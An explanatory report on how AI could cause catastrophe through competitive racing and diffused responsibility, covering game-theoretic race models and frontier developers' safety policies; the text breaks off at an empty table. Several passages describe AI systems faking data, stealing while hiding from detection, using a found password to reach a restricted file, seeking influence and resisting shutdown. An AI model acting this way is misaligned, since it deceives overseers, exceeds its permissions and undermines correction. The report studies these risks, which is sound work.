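# How Advanced AI Could Cause a Catastrophe Through Ordinary Incentives and Diffused Responsibility

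## What is a catastrophe that nobody intends, and how does it differ from misuse or an AI takeover?

An unintended AI catastrophe is harm to a whole society or more that AI helps cause, although nobody intends it and no AI system works against the people who oversee it. Companies compete for customers, employees meet their targets and armed forces try to keep up with their rivals, and together these ordinary actions lead to a disaster that nobody chose. This definition excludes two better-known dangers. In misuse, somebody wants to do damage and AI makes it easier, as when a terrorist group gets help designing a weapon. In an AI takeover, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human wishes and evades or resists correction until people can no longer stop it.

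Researchers call a catastrophe existential if humanity could not recover from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists three such endpoints: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen while people stay alive and even prosperous. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each needs its own argument, because evidence that AI could badly disrupt a society falls far short of showing that it could end humanity's prospects. They also hold that catastrophic behaviour does not imply malevolent intent, and the idea of a catastrophe that nobody intends depends on this.

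### A path of reasonable steps

Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), a post on his blog Cold Takes, describes a scenario of this kind. At first, companies use AI for customer service, and the systems sometimes insult customers or give them false information. This is bad for business, so the companies train the systems to stop, and the problems become much less frequent. Some observers conclude that the market takes care of safety. Later, AI systems do much of scientific research, and the incidents are more serious. Some systems fake data to make their new algorithms look good, and others break into bank accounts to make money. The companies again respond with more training, and the incidents again become rarer.

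By this point people in the industry disagree about whether to go on. Karnofsky imagines the argument between two colleagues, A and B. A points to a chart showing a steep fall in incidents. B replies that the chart would look the same if AI systems had become better at not getting caught, and wants to wait until someone can show that the risk is low. A answers that a less cautious company would go ahead anyway. B suggests asking the government to regulate everyone, and A says that other countries would catch up. A raises the same objection to tighter security and a bigger budget for safety research, because the company has to stay ahead. A's answers are reasonable, and some may well be correct given what rivals are doing. Many companies have the same debate with much the same outcome, and eventually AI systems manage corporate finances, help to draft laws and run fleets of military drones.

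Karnofsky's main story ends in a takeover by AI systems with aims of their own, which falls outside the subject of this report. But he also lists disasters within it, which could follow a similar rush even if training worked as intended and every system did what its user wanted. For instance, companies might sell AI to anyone, until so many people had trained propaganda agents for their own views that nobody could sort truth from noise. He presents the takeover story as a way to picture the danger and says its details are very unlikely to match the future. In a companion piece, *Success without dignity*, he also sees a real chance of avoiding a takeover even if the research field devoted to the problem hardly grows.

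Three terms help explain why A wins the argument and why the ending could go either way. B complains that the company is imposing a risk on the whole world. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the one who makes the decision. For example, a commuter who drives at rush hour makes other people's journeys slightly longer. A's reply, that holding back alone would achieve nothing, describes a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. At a concert, one person stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand too, and soon the whole audience is standing with no better view than before.

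The third term is intent alignment. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Such a system can still make mistakes, just as a friend who shops for you can try to get what you asked for and bring home the wrong coffee. Intent alignment also concerns only a system and its operator, so millions of intent-aligned systems can still impose externalities on everyone else.

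### Whose actions lead to the harm?

In *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, sorted societal harms from AI by accountability, using fault trees, a method borrowed from safety engineering. They assume that AI has contributed to harm on the scale of a society, then ask up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology. For each of the first four questions, a "no" settles the type of harm and a "yes" leads to the next question.

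| Question about the creators | Answer | Type of harm | Within the subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there one unified group, such as a company or a military, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | No | Diffusion of responsibility | Yes |
| Do the creators expect a major impact on society? | No | Bigger than expected | In part |
| Do they expect a substantial risk to society? | No | Worse than expected | In part |
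| Do they intend the AI to harm anyone? | No | Wilful indifference | In part |
| Are they primarily state actors? | No | Criminal weaponisation | No |
| Are they primarily state actors? | Yes | State weaponisation | No |

Diffusion of responsibility is the central case of a catastrophe that nobody intends. In a fictional example, scientists develop a program that anyone can use for free to predict things about people from public and purchasable information. Employers use it to screen out applicants who seem likely to be arrested within a year. Police use it to decide whom to investigate. Innocent people who resemble past convicts struggle to find work, more of them steal to meet basic needs, and the resulting arrests make the predictions seem accurate. No employer or police officer wants this cycle, and none of them could end it alone by behaving better. Critch and Russell place two other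 cases in this category. One is the "production web", an imagined network of fully automated companies that no longer needs people. The other is the real "flash crash" of 2010, in which the trading algorithms of many firms together sank the US stock market for several minutes.

Harm that is bigger than expected fits the subject when it comes from sheer numbers. *TASRA* gives the example of a chatbot that persuades someone to spend a lunch break in Central Park. One person has a relaxing walk, but if a million copies persuade a million people, the park is unbearable. Another story of the same type fits badly because people with bad intentions do the damage. In that story, a company generates hate speech to test its filters, the text leaks by accident, and people who want to stir up hatred use it.

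The category "worse than expected" is even more mixed. In one of its stories, an email assistant learns from whether users send the replies it drafts. Users give it more positive feedback when it makes them nervous about the recipient, so it learns to recommend secrecy and warn of offence, and over some years a large part of the population becomes distrustful. This is clearly a catastrophe that nobody intended, though a slow one. But Critch and Russell also discuss deception and self-preservation under this heading, including a system's possible incentive to stop its user from switching it off. The tree's five questions all concern the human creators, so a takeover by a system whose makers meant well falls into the same category as the email assistant. The tree identifies cases in which no human means harm, but another criterion is needed to exclude those in which an AI system opposes its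 overseers.

Critch and Russell acknowledge that a taxonomy can cover every case and still be useless, as it would be if it sorted harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month. Their own taxonomy is useful because it shows where to look for someone who could have acted differently. It works less well for weapons. Its fourth question is whether the creators intend to harm anyone, so a drone built to deter an attack can fall into the same category as one built for a massacre. A war that both governments were trying to avoid has no natural place in the taxonomy.

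### Accident, misuse and structure

Four years earlier, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe had proposed a division that handles such wars better. Their *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) observed that most discussion recognised only two kinds of risk, misuse and accidents. Misuse means people use AI unethically, most clearly when they do so with malice. An accident means an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Both ideas draw attention to the last step before the harm, and so to one person or one machine whose behaviour needs fixing.

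Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structure, meaning the environment and incentives that shape what everyone does. They assume that in many situations the risk would stay about the same if any one agent behaved differently. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Their historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, European railway timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example illustrates the idea because the trains ran as their operators intended.

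AI and the structure around it can affect each other. If AI analyzed data well enough for one state to track another's missiles and submarines, the second state could no longer count on its ability to strike back after an attack. In a crisis, it would feel pressure to escalate first, even if it wanted only to defend itself. AI might play no part in the fighting that followed. The structure can also change the AI. When one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a person in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project.

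In the Uber case, a single engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have saved that life, so the assumption that one agent makes no difference fails for that crash. At most, it holds for the rate of such crashes, because the same pressures would act on the next engineer and on other companies. Nearly every accident has some structural cause like this, so structural risk is hard to define as a separate category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, acknowledges that a category of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. It seems safer to treat structure as a larger or smaller part of the explanation for a harm than as a separate category.

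Catalogues of AI risk give little space to competitive dynamics, in which a race between developers or states leads them to release unsafe systems. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,612 risks from 65 published classifications, including additions up to March 2025. Only 1% of the entries concern competitive dynamics, though 21% of the documents mention them. These figures show what authors chose to list, not how likely each harm is.

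### Three cases at the border

One case is a firm that knows its product is dangerous and sells it anyway. Critch and Russell call this wilful indifference and illustrate it with a story about a company called X-corp, which lets an automated system test changes to its product and keep whatever attracts more users. The tests show that X-corp grows fastest when its users create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees object, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. An outside auditor cannot understand the system and finds no fault with it.

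X-corp's case counts as a catastrophe that nobody intends, because harm is not its purpose. The company would be just as satisfied with the same profits and no damage, whereas a terrorist would consider a harmless outcome a failure. Slattery and colleagues define intent more broadly. They code a risk as intentional if it results from an *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal, which would include harm that a firm foresees. Under that definition, 34% of the risks they list are intentional, 35% are unintentional, and the rest are unclear.

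X-corp's lack of intent also does not excuse it. In the discussion of a post called *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter took the post to mean that negligent but unintended events might account for most of the risk of an existential catastrophe, and placed such events between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, while the word "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was in the wrong. By his reasoning, calling the harm from X-corp "structural" would understate the firm's blame. Incentives explain why the firm kept going and why a competitor might have done the same, but its managers had been warned and could have chosen differently.

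Suppose a company tells an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to finish a financial report by the evening. The agent needs a restricted file, so it uses a colleague's password that it finds in an old script, completes the report and logs what it did. It broke a rule, and it was arguably not intent-aligned, since the company presumably wanted the rule kept as well as the report finished. But it did nothing to stop anyone from noticing or correcting its actions, so this is still an ordinary unintended harm. If it had deleted the log entry to escape correction, it would have been working against its overseers. The subject excludes that kind of opposition, but not every imperfection in alignment.

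A well-meant fix can push an AI system across this border. In Karnofsky's scenario, companies use training to punish the thefts they detect, and some systems learn to steal only when they are unlikely to be caught. The engineers see fewer incidents and have good reason to think the fix worked.

Systems that training has selected for seeking influence mark the boundary of this subject. The second half of Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* describes how this could happen. Training tries out a great many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for itself would also score well, because doing its job well is a good way to be given more to do. This could happen without any engineer wanting such a system or knowing that it exists. The system would remain useful until some shock, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, caused so many automated systems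 to fail at once that people could not recover. From then on, it would have no reason to cooperate. Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. He worries because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, and it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before they became sophisticated enough to use influence-seeking as a strategy.

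Nobody in this story intends harm, so it meets the first test of the definition, but it fails the second. That failure may be hard to see in practice. Christiano writes that "there isn't a clean line" between a system whose measurable target has stopped tracking what people care about and a system that was never pursuing the target at all. One of his examples, an automated company that one day takes the money and runs, could be either. Another, a law-enforcement system that seizes resources and defends itself against being shut down, is the second kind.

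## Why would developers who see the danger still hurry?

In Karnofsky's scenario, colleague A argues that their company should take the next step because a less cautious one would take it anyway. A never shows that the step is safe. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people decide, can show when A's argument holds.

### A race between two firms

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Two firms are developing the same powerful AI system, and whoever finishes first wins a prize worth 100. Each firm can be careful or hurry. The chance p of a catastrophe is 2% if both are careful, 8% if one hurries and 10% if both do. A firm that hurries beats a careful rival 80% of the time, and otherwise the odds are even. A catastrophe destroys the prize and costs each firm a further amount, L. A firm's expected payoff is therefore:

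(1 − p) × chance of winning × 100 − p × L

| What the firms do | Payoff to the firm | If L = 300 | If L = 1,000 | If L = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 49 − 0.02L | 43 | 29 | 9 |
| The firm hurries and its rival is careful | 73.6 − 0.08L | 49.6 | −6.4 | −86.4 |
| The firm is careful and its rival hurries | 18.4 − 0.08L | −5.6 | −61.6 | −141.6 |
| Both hurry | 45 − 0.10L | 15 | −55 | −155 |

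Suppose L is 300. Hurrying raises a firm's payoff from 43 to 49.6 if its rival is careful, and from −5.6 to 15 if its rival hurries. Each firm does better by hurrying whatever its rival does, so both hurry, and each expects 15 instead of the 43 it would expect if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it lasts as long as L is below 410. At 410, the 24.6 that a firm expects to gain by hurrying past a careful rival equals the expected loss from six extra percentage points of risk.

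If L is 1,000, each firm does best by copying the other. If they trust each other to be careful, both will be, and neither will want to change. But if each expects the other to hurry, both hurry and each expects to lose 55, which is worse than if nobody had tried to build the system. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Both outcomes are stable for any L between 410 and 1,330. Above 1,330, each firm does better by being careful, whatever the other does.

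The thresholds of 410 and 1,330 differ because the first firm to hurry adds six percentage points of risk, while a rival that joins in adds only two more. If the rival also added six, bringing the total risk to 14%, 410 would be the only threshold. If the rival added nothing, L would not affect its decision, and it would hurry however terrible the catastrophe. Much of the disagreement between the published models comes from differences in how much danger a firm adds by joining a race already under way.

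A firm's own L may be tiny compared with society's. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses standard estimates of the value of life to calculate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. At that rate, a catastrophe that killed everyone in a country of 300 million would cost $3,000 trillion. If the prize of 100 stands for $1 trillion, society's L is 300,000, far above the level at which caution is always the better choice. But shareholders can lose no more than their company is worth. If it is worth $1 trillion, its L is at most 100, well within the range that creates a prisoner's dilemma.

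That comparison considers only a company's finances. The people who run the company would also die in the worst catastrophes, and they may care about everyone else, so the L that guides their decisions could be much higher. Lawmakers could also raise L by making developers liable for the damage they cause.

### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

Katja Grace, a researcher who has argued for slowing AI down, denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. That label implies that hurrying is best whatever others do, which may not be true if the winner is likely to share in the disaster. The illustration supports her up to a point, since a firm with an L of 1,000 would be foolish to hurry past a careful rival. If a firm learns that its rival will be careful, it can exploit this by hurrying in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game it has a reason to be careful too.

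How sure a firm must be of its rival's caution before being careful itself depends on L, the firm's loss in a catastrophe. If L is 500, the firm should be careful only if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will be. If L is 1,000, it needs to be only 16% sure. So if developers came to believe that they would lose more in a catastrophe, they could restrain themselves with much less confidence in one another.

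People who favour racing doubt that this applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes one such argument. In a nuclear standoff, neither side fires because the other could fire back. But a country that held off from building AGI could not retaliate if its rival secretly built one and managed to control it. The quoted writer makes an exception only if the chance of doom is well above 50%, and considers a treaty almost impossible to enforce.

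This is a good reason to worry about secret defection, but it makes the strong assumptions that the loser loses everything and that nobody would notice the rival's project in time. It also largely leaves out how racing affects the chance of doom. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing weakens safety research. Much of that research consists of evaluating risks, and an evaluation is of little use if the developer will not stop when the result is bad. Racing developers would therefore have made less progress on safety by the time they reached any given level of capability. For this and other reasons, the paper lowers the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1. The equivalent change in the illustration is to raise the risk when both firms hurry. If that risk were 14% instead of 10%, a firm with an L of 1,000 would be careful even if it knew that its rival was hurrying.

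### How much safety can a leader afford?

The firms in the illustration have only two options, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) each team can choose any level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That team's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

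A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an e of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Its expected payoff is then also about s − d, because success is worth 1 and disaster nothing. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e). Overtaking the leader does not pay as long as:

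s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the runner-up to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of d/e, capped at 1.

For example, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6 produce a safety level of 0.5, so the project ends in disaster half the time. The runner-up could win by dropping its safety to 0.2, but its expected payoff would then be 0.2, the same as if it let the leader win. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Its expected payoff would also be just under 0.5, compared with 0.32 for staying behind. If enmity fell to 0.3, the leader could choose complete safety. With no lead, it would take no precautions.

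Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more can make the race more dangerous. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster. The risk rises to one in three if each team knows only its own capability, and to five in twelve (about 42%) if both capabilities are public.

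A team that knows nothing about either team's capabilities must choose one level of safety for every situation it might be in. Cutting safety slightly would change the result only if the two teams were nearly tied, but the team would bear the extra risk every time it won. When capabilities are public, teams that are nearly tied know it. Each can see that a small cut in safety would decide the race, so they undercut each other until little safety is left.

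This is a weak argument for secrecy. At lower levels of enmity and capability, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own, though it is lowest, at 50%, when no team knows even its own. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can undermine the trust rivals need to reach an agreement. A team also cannot easily remain ignorant of its own progress once it has a product to sell.

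### Why might a race continue at a loss?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) opens with the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. In 1942, some of the project's physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, later recalled thinking that it would be better to live under Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. According to the account Polborn cites, Compton then decided to accept a risk of up to about three in a million. The calculated risk was slightly lower, and the project continued.

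Polborn calls the precision of that figure a fantasy, because the physicists could not know how likely they were to be using the wrong theory. Bomb designers did sometimes use the wrong theory. An early hydrogen bomb test was two and a half times as powerful as they had calculated.

In Polborn's model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but the chance of a catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. The other players can therefore match the loosest one without adding danger, so they all end up at the same level. Whether that level is stable depends only on the player who most wants to win, since that player has the strongest reason to loosen its restrictions further.

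Complete recklessness is always stable in this model, because a player who became careful alone would be less likely to win and wouldn't reduce the danger. The same is true in the version of the illustration where a second hurrying firm adds no risk. Safer outcomes may also be stable, and players might agree on the safest of them. But if a small technical advantage is very likely to decide who wins, recklessness becomes the only stable outcome, even when every player cares far more about surviving than winning.

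*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stays out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

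But the Chicago model also weakens A's argument that holding back alone achieves nothing. If one firm can convince its rivals that it will invest more in safety and move more slowly, they slow down too, and all can end up better off. Convincing them is difficult, and a public promise that the firm could break without consequence would not be enough.

Bueno de Mesquita suggests that the model could explain why company leaders warn of catastrophe and call for regulation while they spend billions on development. Rules that bind every company would relieve the pressure on each to hurry. This is plausible, but calls for regulation are poor evidence of a company's motives, since a large company might also want rules that its smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

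The models differ on whether adding competitors makes a race more dangerous. In the Chicago model, it does. In Polborn's earlier model, two rivals can be the worst case, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are many contestants. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the effect depends on what teams know about each other's capabilities. When capabilities are public, with an enmity of 1 and capabilities up to 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to about 67%. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters enough, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. So these models give no general reason to merge AI companies or break them up for the sake of safety.

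### When a worse catastrophe does not deter

Tan (2025) reaches the most pessimistic result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In Tan's model, two players are about to finish an AGI worth V. Deploying it costs I and has a probability π of being safe. If it is unsafe, both players lose D, no matter which of them deployed it. In the simplest version, the winner takes everything, so the player who deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the player who waits expects −(1 − π)D.

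The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player deploys first or comes second, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Deploying first is better than coming second whenever V is greater than I/π, but it is better than nobody deploying only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where each player deploys at an expected loss because otherwise the other would deploy.

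Suppose that I is 10 and π is 0.9. A player will race to deploy once V passes about 11. If D is 100, deployment is worthwhile only when V is above about 22. If D is 1,000, the threshold rises to about 122, but the players still deploy at 11. Making the catastrophe ten times worse therefore doesn't deter them, and it widens the range of values over which they act against their own interests.

This result concerns the size of the loss, though Tan describes it in the abstract as higher catastrophic risk failing to deter the race. A higher *probability* of catastrophe does deter the players somewhat, because they are less likely to enjoy the prize. If π falls from 0.9 to 0.5, they wait until V reaches 20.

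Fear of catastrophe can speed up the race if each player thinks its own system is safer. If a player believes that its AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 88%, it expects that deploying first will lower the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. If the player's loss from a catastrophe, D, is 1,000, that reduction is worth 20 to it. This is more than the deployment cost of 10, so the player would deploy even if the AGI had no economic value. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium" and sees the same reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. All three had an interest in presenting their participation as good for the world, and a company that cared only about money could say the same things. But the reasoning can also be sincere, and two players who each believe they are the safer one will both hurry, even though at least one of them is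 wrong.

In Tan's model, D cancels out only if a player is certain that its rival will deploy if it does not deploy now, with the same chance of disaster. If the rival is years away, waiting gives safety research more time, and the size of D matters again. Tan accepts this and expects reliable monitoring to calm the early part of a race, when a leader can see that nobody is close behind. Near the end, the same information might lead a developer that is behind to panic and rush out an unsafe system because it sees its rival about to succeed.

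According to Tan, another model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), gives a more hopeful result, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because their players choose before the race begins, while his are already racing. In the illustration, his players resemble a firm that has already seen its rival hurry and cannot add to the risk by joining in.

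The result also depends on how much the winner takes. If the player who comes second receives a quarter of the prize, V has to be twice as high before anyone deploys, and if the players share the prize equally, neither has a reason to go first. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain of this kind, in which a laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without enforcement, but if the rewards of being ahead are high, whether it holds depends on how far apart the two are.

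### Doesn't competition also reward safety?

In these models, safety mainly slows a developer down, but in many markets it also helps sell the product. Carmakers advertise crash protection, and parents pay extra for a safer child seat. Developers in Karnofsky's scenario fix their rude chatbots under the same pressure.

Allan Dafoe, who proposed the idea of structural risk with Zwetsloot, accepts that competition will encourage safety when safety helps a company win. He claims that a company in a close race will first neglect the precautions that don't help it compete. Limiting the claim this way makes it harder to refute, since any precaution a company does take might have helped it compete. But the claim can be tested by looking at precautions that customers cannot see and that mainly protect other people.

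*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies a similar distinction to AI companies. It predicts that fierce competition will lead them to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. But it argues that companies neglect research into rare catastrophes, and cites reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. These reports do not establish that competition was the cause, since poor planning could also explain the rush. They do concern the kind of precaution Dafoe's claim describes, because few customers would notice if a company shortened a test for catastrophic risk.

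Dafoe also thinks a race can erode safety even when the danger falls only on the racers. They may rationally accept a greater risk to themselves in order to keep up with a rival.

### An experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race of this kind, analysing the choices of 338 participants recruited online. Each played a company competing with one other. In every round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also earned them more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

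Unsafe choices created a risk only for the player who made them. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and neither held. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found practically no difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate task, to predict their choices in the race, but it did not.

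The difference between a maximum risk of 60% and one of 90% should have mattered to the players. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 points. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 27 points at the 60% maximum and about 7 at the 90% maximum. Yet behaviour hardly changed, possibly because a single Unsafe round was enough to beat a rival who always chose Safe, and in a nine-round race it carried only a 10% chance of a setback even at the 90% maximum.

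After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied their opponents. When two players were level, one who had just chosen Safe had almost twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the assurance game, in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. But players might also have copied out of resentment, or because they took the opponent's choice as a hint about how to play.

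The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Among pairs who had both just chosen Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result barely met the usual significance threshold of 0.05 in an analysis that accounted for each player's first choice (p = 0.048), and missed it in one that did not (p = 0.113). A search through many possible patterns will produce some results near that threshold by chance. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against an opponent who chose Safe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe.

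The experiment also omits the externality central to the formal models, because no player's recklessness could hurt anyone else. When the maximum risk was 10%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect to score slightly more than two who always chose Safe, so hurrying together did not leave the pair worse off. The participants were members of the public playing for points. Company executives have far more at stake, and they have advisers, regulators and years in which to negotiate.

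Such an experiment also cannot supply the numbers that the models need. Tan says that neither the loss from a catastrophe nor the chance of avoiding one can be observed in practice. How much a precaution slows a developer matters just as much. In the two-firm illustration, suppose that hurrying gives a firm a 60% chance of beating a careful rival instead of 80%. The thresholds for L then fall from 410 and 1,330 to about 103 and 410. A firm with an L of 500, which previously had to be 75% sure that its rival would be careful before being careful itself made sense, would now do better to be careful whatever its rival did.

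## Have AI companies been able to slow down when they saw danger?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published policies on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. If colleague A is right about the race, we should expect companies to weaken these promises as rivals catch up, and no company to stop work on its own. Events in 2025 and 2026 fit the first prediction fairly well but the second badly, because OpenAI and its closest rival, Anthropic, each stopped important work in 2026 while competitors carried on. These stoppages usually lasted a few weeks.

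### Weaker promises

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised not to release a model until the right safeguards were in place, and to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3 so that it would know what to look for next. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had not fully kept its promise to define level 4. By then its policy gave broad capability thresholds for that level, but lacked the detailed tests for warning signs promised in 2023. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

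Competition may have had nothing to do with this. It is hard to write tests for abilities that no model has yet, and Anthropic may have found the task harder than it expected. The third version of the policy, in force since February 2026, is clearer evidence of yielding to competition. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and now expects to delay only while it has a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in the model by Armstrong and colleagues behaves in much the same way. It gives up some of its lead to take safety precautions, which it cannot do when the race is level.

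Ten months earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements for handling dangerous capabilities if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

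The judgement about overall risk matters most. OpenAI's clause lets it loosen its requirements in the situation that Polborn's model assumes, where matching the least careful player adds no danger. But a second dangerous model may well add to the danger of the first, for instance by giving attackers another system to try. The company that wants to release the second model would itself decide whether doing so adds danger.

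A company can change course quickly when a rival pulls ahead. *AI Roundup 147* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" that December after Google's Gemini 3 beat GPT-5 on key benchmarks. He ordered staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and reportedly shelved work on advertising and shopping agents. Because these were commercial projects, the episode is evidence of strong competitive pressure but doesn't show that safety suffered. Google had just released Gemini 3 Deep Think after delaying it for safety evaluations.

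### People who left and people who stayed

An employee who thinks a company is moving too fast can resign, but the race may speed up as a result. Anthropic began in 2021 with researchers who left OpenAI because they feared it was not on a path to develop AI safely. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the two companies have been closely matched since Anthropic launched its chatbot, Claude, in 2023. The founders may have been right about OpenAI, but their departure gave it a strong competitor. Their reasoning fits Tan's "saviour premium", the benefit a developer sees in finishing ahead of rivals it considers less safe.

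Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He has since given talks to employees of AI companies. He told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that people at these companies continuously have "conflicted feelings" and ask whether they should stop and whether they are the good guys. He thinks those who work on scaling up AI are doing something wrong.

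In July 2026, employees who had stayed at AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). Its signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Fortune found the letter's language careful and slightly vague. Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, wrote more bluntly, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

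The companies had already taken a similar position. In June, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, not private companies acting alone. According to Fudan University's summary of a report, apparently Anthropic's, a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint one, because the laboratory would fall behind without making the world much safer. This is A's argument almost word for word. Within weeks, OpenAI had to decide whether to pause alone.

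### Six decisions to hold back

Companies have put off individual releases. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed for the second time the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reported that Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests and did not know how long they would take. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also held back training.

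| What the company held back | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|
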